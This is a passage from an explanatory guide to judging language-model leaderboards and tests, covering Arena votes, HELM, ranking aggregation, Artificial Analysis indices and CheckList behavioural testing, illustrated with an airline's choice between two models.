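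Removals can also break the chain of comparisons. If no model in one group has been compared with a model in another, the votes can't show which group is stronger. The method also fails if one group has won every battle between them, because moving the groups' scores further apart always improves the fit.

### What the organisers changed

The paper made five recommendations. By April 2026, Arena had adopted some of them.

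| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Any developer may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
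| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena also changed how it calculates and labels scores. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to votes involving models that appear often, so that frequent appearances don't dominate the results. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. In September it replaced this with a "preliminary" label for any model that had first appeared anonymously. The newer rule covers more models, but the current policy keeps the label until there are "enough fresh votes", without giving a number.

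The label is a sensible way to guard against lucky variants. A buyer who sees it should wait, but if a model has received many thousands of votes since its release, the buyer can largely stop worrying about luck. The label does less about developers who tune their models to voters' tastes. It also doesn't show how many variants the developer tried, which was the information Willison had asked for.

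### Votes for style

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as to what it says. Willison observed that answers with bulleted lists, or of certain lengths, tend to do better. Arena can correct for this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ + *cs*)/400))

Here *s* is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer one is, and *c* is the effect of that difference on votes. The computer estimates *c* together with the scores.

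Suppose A's draft replies beat B's in 55% of votes, a lead of 35 points, but A's are usually twice as long. If the votes show that doubling an answer's length adds 50 points, B would lead by 15 points at equal length. This correction assumes that length and quality are separate. Some longer answers win because they contain something useful that the shorter ones left out, and the formula may count part of that usefulness as style. The airline might still prefer the corrected score, since its customers want short replies.

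The effect of style also varies with the kind of question. In August 2025 Arena went back to the plain formula for its leaderboard of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently from votes in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began to correct for two other biases, after it started counting votes from battles that it inserts into people's ordinary conversations with a model. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

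### Who pays for the ranking

Arena began as a student project. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) says customers pay according to how much they use. By late June 2026, Arena's sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive and co-founder, gives the company's own figures of more than 82 million votes in total and 10 million visitors a month.

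LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026 and said that Felicis and the University of California's investment office had led the round. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena therefore earns money from some of the developers it ranks. This doesn't show that customers get better ranks, and Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its data so that outsiders can check the results. But the companies that pay Arena would not welcome a rule requiring developers to publish every private score. In May 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, whereas the 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data" from the platform. Releasing all the votes would be the better safeguard, because outsiders could then recalculate every published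 score.

### What votes measure well

Votes are good evidence of which answers people prefer on prompts they choose themselves. Few other public measures cover open-ended requests on this scale. Developers also can't obtain next month's prompts in advance, even if they can guess some. If the airline were choosing a general assistant for its office staff to use however they liked, an Arena lead of 100 points would be worth taking seriously.

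However, the people who vote are not a random sample of all users. Singh and colleagues say they tend to be software developers and to like puzzles and mathematics. They cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so it could not test how models handle a long contract.

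Votes are also a poor test of whether a reply is correct when the voter doesn't know the facts. A customer who asks about a cancelled flight may well prefer a warm reply that wrongly promises a full refund to a correct one that offers a voucher. Adjusting for the length of replies or their use of lists would not fix this.

The airline can run a better vote itself. Its agents could compare drafts by A and B for the same real messages, without seeing which model wrote which and with the order shuffled each time. With only two models, the staff can count wins instead of computing Bradley-Terry scores. If agents truly prefer one model's drafts 60% of the time, about 190 messages give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The agents should have the fare rules open while they vote, to check the promises in each draft.

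## What a single ranking hides and what it rewards

Even if B's lead over A survives all these checks, the airline still has to pay for every reply, wait for it and deal with the mistakes. None of this affects a model's place on most leaderboards. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses economics to describe this mismatch.

### The leaderboard and the user as consumers

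In economics, utility is the benefit a consumer gets from a good. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat both the leaderboard and the user as consumers of models. They admit that this is an unusual way to think about a leaderboard, but it lets them compare the two on the same terms. The leaderboard's utility is easier to picture as that of a developer who only wants to climb it. In symbols, for a model *m*,

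U(leaderboard) = *f*( rank of *m* )

U(user) = *g*( accuracy, speed, compactness, fairness, … )

Nobody knows the exact shape of *f* or *g*, and *g* differs from one user to the next. The argument requires only that a better rank never lowers *f*, and that improving any one input never lowers *g* if the others stay the same.

A leaderboard can therefore fail to reward a gain in accuracy that users would value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple word-sequence model scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and a large BERT-based model 92%. They argue that some users would be happy with a small, fast model that scores 85%, but the leaderboard gives developers no reason to build one. Such a model would rank second, though, so the example works only if developers care mainly about first place.

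They also draw the user's utility as a smooth curve, but it isn't always smooth. If the airline can't tolerate misdirecting more than 15% of its messages, an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 80% is no use to it. But the airline's threshold comes from the job and, unlike a model's rank, doesn't depend on competitors' scores.

Most leaderboards also ignore the cost of running a model. Suppose A's one-point lead on labelling is real, the airline receives a million messages a year, and A costs three cents more per message (all invented). The airline would pay an extra $30,000 a year to avoid 10,000 misdirected messages, or $3 each. A, the more accurate model, is therefore the better buy only if redirecting a message takes more than $3 of an agent's working time.

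The third omission is robustness, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take to include fairness. A model gets no credit for handling unfamiliar text, or for serving every group of customers equally well, unless doing so happens to raise its score on the test data. Some leaderboards gave some of the omitted information even in 2020. The one for SNLI, a language inference dataset, listed each model's size, though size did not affect the ranking.

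Developers have built more efficient models even though leaderboards did not reward them for it. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and kept 97% of its language ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept this, and claim only that developers would build more such models if leaderboards rewarded efficiency.

### A ranking for each user

Because users want different things, no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose that leaderboards require developers to report size, training time, energy use and speed. Users could then decide how much each measure counts, exclude models that are too large or slow, and get their own ranking. A small laboratory that couldn't afford to train the most accurate model could still compete on efficiency.

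They also suggest a fixed ranking for each type of user, such as programmers of online games, who need fast answers. The designers of each ranking would have to estimate what its users value. They could ask users how much they would pay to cut a model's delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or infer it from the models they already use. But companies rarely publish usage figures, and if people picked a model because it ranked first, a ranking based on their choices would resemble the old one.

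Some of this has since happened. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its Intelligence Index, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score in November at about 15% of Astra's cost. The company also identifies the models on the "Pareto frontier", those for which no other model is both cheaper and better. Users can therefore narrow the list before deciding how to weigh cost against performance, but they still have to choose among the models on the frontier.

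### HELM's seven measures

Another response is to measure more qualities. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, introduced HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University. They listed the ways people might use a language model and the qualities they might want from it before choosing what to test. This made it clear what the benchmark left out, such as languages other than English.

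HELM had 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a kind of text and a language. In each one, Liang and colleagues tried to measure seven things:

- accuracy
- calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness to changes such as typos
- fairness, for example across dialects
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

They managed 98 of the 112 combinations, and ran 30 models under the same conditions.

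The extra measures showed weaknesses that accuracy had hidden. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, ranked third for accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, with 72.6%. When the researchers altered the questions and counted the worst result for each, its score fell to 38.9%. Measures could also conflict. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, but better calibrated on a set of science questions.

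However, the extra measures often ranked models in much the same order as accuracy did. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three. Some correlation was to be expected, because HELM measures robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered questions. The separate results for each task were at least as informative. On one task, deciding which studies belong in a systematic review, text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%, while several models with lower overall scores reached 97.5%. These models are long out of date, but a buyer who wanted help with systematic reviews would have chosen badly by picking the overall winner.

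### How the average picks the winner

A table with dozens of numbers for each model is hard to use, so most leaderboards combine the numbers. The method they use can determine which model wins. For example, two imaginary models, X and Y, might be tested on three tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 70 | 70 | 78.3 | 1 |
| Y | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74.0 | 2 |

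X has the higher mean score, but Y scores higher on more tasks. If the tasks are three equally common types of message, X will handle more messages correctly. If the airline needs at least 72% on every type, only Y is good enough. The ranking by average also depends on the weights, since X comes out ahead only if task 1 counts for more than 16% of the total.

Counting wins treats X's 21-point lead on task 1 the same as each of Y's four-point leads elsewhere. Averaging keeps the margins but assumes that a point is worth the same on every task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that averaging favours models that improve on the tasks where points are easiest to gain.

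They compare a leaderboard to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. GLUE averages scores, while HELM ranks models by how often they beat other models. For benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task, Zhang and Hardt apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining the orders can do all of the following:

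- produce a ranking for every possible set of task results
- put one model above another whenever every task does
- prevent any single task from always deciding the result
- rank two models using only how the tasks order those two

Rankings based on win rates fail the last condition. Zhang and Hardt show this by comparing three models, here called P, Q and R, on nine tasks and then adding a fourth model, S.

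| Number of tasks | Order before S | Order after S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S is added, P and Q each win 10 of their one-to-one comparisons across the nine tasks, and R wins 7. Q beats S on all nine tasks, but P beats S on only six, so adding S puts Q ahead of P by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for P, an error that doesn't affect the order.) P's and Q's results on the tasks haven't changed, and P still beats Q on six of the nine.

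A mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. However, the mean is sensitive to how the tasks are weighted.

### Why varied benchmarks give unstable ranks

To measure that sensitivity in seven benchmarks that use averages, Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of the correct labels with random ones. Random labels pull every model's score on a task towards chance, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on that task. This affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. In the example above, randomising about 62% of the labels on task 1 would be enough to put Y ahead of X.

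The researchers used a computer to search for the mix of random labels that disturbed each ranking most. They compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which ranges from 0 when every task ranks the models identically to 1 when the task rankings have nothing in common.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
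| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

The OpenLLM leaderboard had six tasks, ranging from school mathematics to common sense. Across the benchmarks, diversity and this kind of instability had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for eleven benchmarks based on win rates, where the researchers measured instability by adding lower-ranked models instead of random labels. On more than half of these eleven, at least one leading model could move by half the length of the list or more.

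These are worst cases, found by a search that could randomise 99% of a task's labels. That almost removes the task, so it is odd that Zhang and Hardt call the change "irrelevant". When at least half of the labels had to stay, the share of OpenLLM pairs that changed order fell to 13%. The trade-off is also partly arithmetic, because weights can't matter much if all the tasks rank the models the same way. A benchmark that repeated one task a hundred times would be perfectly stable but no better than the single task.

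Their result is still a problem for a leaderboard presented as both covering many abilities and identifying the best model overall. On a varied benchmark, an arbitrary choice of weights, such as SuperGLUE's equal weights, can determine which model ranks first.

### Guessing at the top of an index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a current example of how much depends on the weights. The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October 2026 combines nine evaluations and gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. One evaluation, AA-Omniscience, asks 3,000 factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its accuracy score makes up 10% of the index, and a score for not guessing makes up another 5%, according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate of guessing, which it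 calls the hallucination rate, as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index. The next three models were about three points apart, but they differed widely in how often they guessed. The company reported the guessing rates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

| Model | Index score | Hallucination rate |
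|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |

Guessing has a weight of 5%, so the 48-point difference between Astra and Carbon accounts for only 2.4 points on the index. If that weight rose to about 9% and the others shrank in proportion, the two models would roughly tie, and at any higher weight Carbon would lead. Because the published scores are rounded, the exact weight at which they tie could be anywhere from 7% to 11%.

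A model with a high hallucination rate can still give few wrong answers, because the rate leaves out the questions it gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly, which is about 57% of the questions it did not get right. Despite this high hallucination rate, it had the best net score because it answered so many questions correctly. A low rate is not necessarily impressive either. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

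Which figure matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose the airline now separates the wrong answers to its 200 fare-rule questions from the questions the model passed to an agent (this breakdown is also invented).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Passed to an agent | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| B | 162 | 30 | 8 | 79% |

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *k*, A is worth 150 − 10*k* and B is worth 162 − 30*k*. B is better only if *k* is below 0.6. A wrongly promised refund probably costs the airline far more than a right answer saves it, so the airline should prefer A, although B has the higher accuracy.

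The contents of the index also change. In June 2026 its largest part was GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which made up 20% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The October version dropped it. When Artificial Analysis launched that version, it reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. The new version relied more on private test sets and replaced some easy questions, and either change could have widened the gap.

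Other indices also hide differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's overall index. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on that index by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A programming team that looked only at the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its work.

A high index score may also reveal little about what a model is like to work with. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that most users' feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra had been negative, largely because the model was bad at working out what they wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a survey, but he also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

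### Distrusting rankings and using them anyway

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, three of whom worked on language processing, about how they used leaderboards. The team concluded that all eight distrusted rankings but still used them as "weak priors", or rough starting points for narrowing the choice of model.

The details support a more modest conclusion. Five of the eight people had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to filter models. In the study's own chart, six people, not eight, were both sceptical of leaderboards and used them. The study shows more clearly that leaderboards mattered less than colleagues did. Seven people relied mainly on recommendations from others, and one put the share at 90%. Seven also tested models themselves, often stopping at the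 first one that was good enough.

The eight people interviewed wanted changes similar to those Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed. Seven wanted leaderboards to show cost, and five wanted separate scores for particular tasks or fields. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because they found the votes easier to interpret. The interviewers had shown everyone examples of both kinds, so some were giving a first impression. The study recruited its participants through one university and personal contacts, and with only eight of them it can show that these attitudes exist but not how common they are.

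### What rankings reward in research

Leaderboards affect researchers' work even when the researchers don't trust them. All three language researchers in the study said peer reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top models. One participant said reviewers had asked why a paper did not use a larger model, but the researcher could not afford the computing power. The participants from other fields reported no such pressure, and one said papers on human-computer interaction could use older models. The pressure seems to come more from a field's customs than from the leaderboard itself.

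A single ranking can steer effort towards whatever raises a score. Card and colleagues found that many of the record gains claimed on SST-2 were too small to detect reliably, which suggests that researchers were publishing gains with little meaning. Reiter (2022), a computer scientist who works on text generation, argues that leaderboards draw researchers towards building models and away from cleaning data, which often matters more in real applications. Critics interviewed in TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* (2021) shared a frustration with the focus on the top score. These opinions are informed, but they don't measure how much useful work the field lost.

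A related worry is that everyone optimises for the same few datasets. HELM, launched in 2022, provides some evidence of this. Liang and colleagues looked up which datasets developers and later researchers had already used to test more than 40 language models. A few, such as HellaSwag and the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, were popular, but nobody had tested any of the models on several of HELM's 16 core scenarios.

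But the same survey also found too little overlap in the datasets that papers used. The papers used 405 datasets in all, and a model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios on average. The original papers on Google's T5 and a major Anthropic model had no dataset in common, so readers could not compare the models directly. HELM raised the average coverage to 96%. Even if the field relied too heavily on a few favourite datasets, it needed more common tests to compare models.

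This need for comparison is also the best argument for leaderboards. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves call them "remarkably successful" at producing more accurate models. The history of speech recognition and ImageNet supports this argument, since rankings let researchers see which methods worked and copy them quickly. Hardt argues that a ranking can do this even if its scores are unreliable. But datasets also grew and computers got faster over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the progress came from competition for the top place.

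Researchers can also change what a leaderboard rewards. Developers of question-answering systems had little reason to teach them to decline questions until 2018, when a second version of SQuAD included questions with no answer in the passage. After that, a system that always guessed lost marks. Organisers who want models that are cheaper, fairer or less likely to guess can make those qualities count towards the rank, though developers will then have a reason to game those measures too.

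## Writing behavioural tests with CheckList

The airline can't control what a public leaderboard measures, but it can write its own tests for the behaviour it needs. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, makes this fairly quick. Testers list the capabilities a job requires and choose the kinds of test that suit each one. They then write sentence templates, fill them with words, run the model on the results and count the failures.

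### Deciding what to test

Engineers can test most software one component at a time, but a language model has no separate component for negation or dates. CheckList therefore starts from ten capabilities that matter in most language tasks. The airline could interpret them as follows.

| Capability | A check the airline could make |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "The crew were dismal" is a complaint |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, opposites, categories) | Replacing "suitcase" with "bag" leaves the label the same |
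| Robustness | So does misspelling "baggage" |
| Named entities | So does replacing "Madrid" with "Lisbon" |
| Fairness | So does changing the customer's name from Emily to Fatima |
| Order of events | If a lost bag has since arrived, the message no longer belongs with lost baggage |
| Negation | "I didn't love the food" is a complaint |
| Coreference (who "he" or "it" refers to) | "My husband has a ticket. Can he change it?" is about the husband's ticket |
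| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | "You cancelled my flight" and "I cancelled my flight" need different replies |
| Logic | Swapping the order of two requests leaves the label the same |

Ribeiro and colleagues expect users to add capabilities of their own. The airline might add messages that switch between two languages.

The testers then draw a grid, with the capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled cases that check one behaviour, such as the negated compliments that Google's sentiment service often misread. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, such as replacing one city with another. A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to a message should never make the predicted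 sentiment more positive.

Some cells of the grid stay empty because not every type of test suits every capability. Testing a capability in more than one way is still worthwhile where possible, because one type of test can miss failures that another finds. Google's service, for example, failed none of the simple labelled cases on named entities but 20.8% of the invariance cases in which the testers swapped one location for another.

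### Sixty sentences from one template

For negation, the airline's staff can reuse the template from the test of Google's service, "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}". They choose three negations ("didn't", "didn't exactly" and "can't say I"), four verbs ("love", "like", "enjoy" and "appreciate") and five nouns ("food", "flight", "seat", "service" and "lounge"). That makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, all mild complaints. The staff run both models on these sentences and count the failures (the numbers are invented).

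| Negation | Sentences | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| didn't | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| didn't exactly | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| can't say I | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 12 | 2 |
| Failure rate | | 20% | 3.3% |

A leads by a point on the 1,000 real messages but does much worse on these 60 sentences, and nearly all its failures involve "can't say I". The staff could test whether A fails on indirect negation in general by adding "wouldn't say I" and similar phrases. Adding more nouns would reveal little about this weakness. The 20% is a share of the 60 sentences, not of customers' messages, few of which contain a negated compliment.

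The staff should read the sentences before they run them. If one of the five nouns made no sense in the template, it would spoil 12 of the 60 sentences (three negations times four verbs), the same number that A failed.

Thinking of words to fill the slots takes time, so CheckList's software suggests some. It leaves a gap in a sentence such as "I really ___ the flight" and uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to suggest words for it, including "enjoyed", "liked" and "regret". The user sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists, which can also fill other templates. The software comes with lists of names, cities, nationalities and religions, and with ready-made alterations such as swapping two neighbouring letters to imitate a typo.

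### When a case counts as a failure

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, give the three types of test a common definition. Each test case consists of one or more inputs and a rule that returns 1 if the model's outputs are as expected and 0 if they aren't. Let *f*(*x*) be the label a model gives to an input *x*, *s*(*x*) its score for positive sentiment, from 0 to 1, and *x′* an altered version of *x*. The rule returns 1 under these conditions:

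- minimum functionality test: *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *y* is the expected label
- invariance test: *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every altered version *x′*
- directional expectation test: the outputs for *x* and every *x′* stand in a stated relation, for example *s*(*x′*) ≤ *s*(*x*) if each *x′* adds an insult

The failure rate is then

failure rate = 1 − (sum of the results) / (number of cases)

Ribeiro and colleagues relaxed the conditions for altered inputs so that tiny changes in a model's output would not count. In their invariance tests, a model fails only if its label changes and its probability also moves by more than 0.1. Suppose a model labels any tweet that scores above 0.5 as positive. If changing "Cuba" to "Canada" moves a tweet's score from 0.52 to 0.48, the label changes but the model passes. The model would fail if the score fell from 0.58 to 0.44, but it would pass if the score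 fell from 0.95 to 0.65, because the label would stay the same.

In CheckList's directional tests on sentiment, a model fails if its score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1. For example, if adding "You are lame" to a tweet raises its score from 0.30 to 0.45, the model fails. If the score stays at 0.30, the model passes, though it may have ignored the insult.

Only minimum functionality tests need labels, and one label can cover hundreds of cases generated from a template. The other two types compare a model's outputs with each other, so the airline can run them on its thousands of old, unlabelled messages. A directional test can also specify what the new label should be. The staff could add "My flight leaves in two hours and I need to change it" to almost any message and expect the label for booking changes, because they decided earlier that the more urgent request determines the label.

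If the airline's language model returns only a label, without a probability, the staff can't apply the 0.1 tolerance. They can instead measure how often the label changes when they run the same message twice. If it changes 3% of the time, a 4% failure rate after adding typos is nothing to worry about. The failure rate also depends on the number of alterations per case, because by Luz de Araujo and Roth's definition a case fails if any alteration changes the label. A model that changes its label after 2% of alterations would fail about 18% of cases with ten independent alterations each (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but only 2% of cases with one.

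Software engineers call these metamorphic tests, because they check the relation between outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from 44 papers, including the trivial one in which nothing changes. They ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and the models failed 18% on average. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults, so the staff should read a sample of failures before they act on a failure rate.

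### What the original tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid sentiment analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on the film-review dataset SST-2. The table gives failure rates, in per cent, for some of their tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
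|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Changed location (invariance) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Added insult (directional) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Change of mind: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
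| Late negation: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Interrupted negation: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

All three commercial services failed almost every case in which the negation came late in the sentence. BERT failed 84.8% of these cases, although it had scored 92.7% on SST-2. RoBERTa had scored about two points higher on SST-2, at 94.8%, and failed 7.2%. The benchmark scores did not indicate that the two models would differ so much on this test. Checking BERT on the benchmark's own negations would not have revealed its weakness either. About 18% of SST-2's validation items contain a negation of some kind, and BERT got 91.5% of those right, but many of them probably contain other words that give the answer away.

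The research models did better than the commercial services on almost every test that didn't require a neutral answer. This is surprising because they had learned about sentiment from film reviews, while the tests used tweets and remarks about airlines. Their failures on neutral sentences are partly due to how they were trained and scored. BERT failed 98.4% of cases like "This aircraft is not private", but its training data had only positive and negative labels, and the testers counted any score between one third and two thirds as neutral.

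The commercial services also passed a simple fairness test by labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. BERT always labelled such sentences negative when the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

BERT and RoBERTa had even closer scores on a second benchmark, in which a model has to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.1% and RoBERTa 91.3%, both above the human figure. One behavioural test paired a question about someone's life before becoming an agent with one about their life afterwards. BERT called every pair duplicates, while RoBERTa made no mistakes. But RoBERTa was worse at telling "is" from "used to be", with a failure rate of 96.8% against BERT's 61.8%.

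Some of the failures suggest which shortcut a model had learned. In 98.6% of cases, RoBERTa failed to recognise that pairs of questions like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" have the same meaning. It also wrongly treated every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as equivalent. Random guessing would have got about half of each kind right. RoBERTa seems to have relied on the order of the names, which changes in the first pair and stays the same in the second.

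For reading comprehension, the researchers tested a larger version of BERT trained on SQuAD, where its F1 score was 93.2. F1 measures how far a model's answers overlap with the correct ones. When the researchers told the model that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, then asked who is not an actor, it answered "Mark". It failed every case of this kind, and every case that depended on "he" and "she" or on "the former" and "the latter".

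Templates also made it easy to test for stereotypes. The testers gave the model passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the doctor was a woman, the model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the doctor was a man, it wrongly chose the woman in 3.2%. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the woman in 60.5% of cases where the secretary was a man, and the man in 4.0% of cases where the secretary was a woman.

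### Two studies of people using CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues had written all these tests themselves, so they also studied whether others could use the method. They invited the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own collections of negations and emojis. It also added new examples after fixing bugs that customers reported. The researchers explained CheckList without showing the team the tests they had written.

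The team came up with about 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests, and had time to run about 20. Some covered things the researchers had missed, such as hashtags ("#IHateYou") and indirect negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many bugs it had not known about, and said it would make CheckList part of its routine.

This is encouraging, but the paper gives no count of the bugs. There was also no comparison group, so five hours of concentrated testing by any method might have found new bugs. Ribeiro worked at Microsoft's research arm, so the team was not an entirely independent judge.

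The other study was a controlled experiment in which 18 people with experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test BERT on the Quora questions. Six worked unaided, six had short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and six had both these and the template software. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. The participants rated each bug from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted those rated 3 ("worth investigating and fixing") or higher.

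| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools found almost three times as many bugs as those without. Most of the gain seems to have come from the list of capabilities. The templating software multiplied the number of cases per test by 40, but the average number of bugs rose only from 5.5 to 6.2, which could easily be chance with six people in each group. The researchers observed that some people without templates tested the right idea with too few variations to expose a fault. But if the airline has only an afternoon, the staff should work through the ten capabilities, even if they write every sentence by hand.

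The participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, which could have favoured those who had put in more effort. The researchers had another person rate the bugs as a check, and the totals were nearly identical. Only one of the 18 participants had worked with the Quora questions before, so the results apply more to newcomers to a task than to experts.

### Older suites and contrast sets

People tested language software with hand-written sentences long before CheckList. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) names the Hewlett-Packard test suite of 1987 and TSNLP, a European project of the 1990s, as two of the best known. TSNLP's designers wrote test items in English, French and German for grammar checkers and parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence. Each item contained one grammatical feature or a controlled combination of features, and some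 were deliberately ungrammatical. In *TSNLP*, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues wanted the suites to serve managers and customers as well as researchers, much as the airline wants to use its own.

These suites let testers control what they tested, while collections of real text showed how often each feature occurs. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), such suites fell out of favour for a couple of decades and then returned, often under the name of challenge sets, to examine neural networks. The sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues used to expose BERT's shortcut are a challenge set. Many of these sets focus on difficult cases from a single task, usually natural language inference. CheckList added a list of capabilities that applies to many tasks, included easy cases as well, and altered real text so that testers would not depend entirely on artificial sentences.

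In the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a related method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts make small changes to existing test items, usually so that the right answer changes. The resulting contrast sets stay close to the benchmark's own text, while a CheckList template can cover something the benchmark lacks. Experts also have to write and label each item in a contrast set, which is slower than filling in a template.

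### HateCheck

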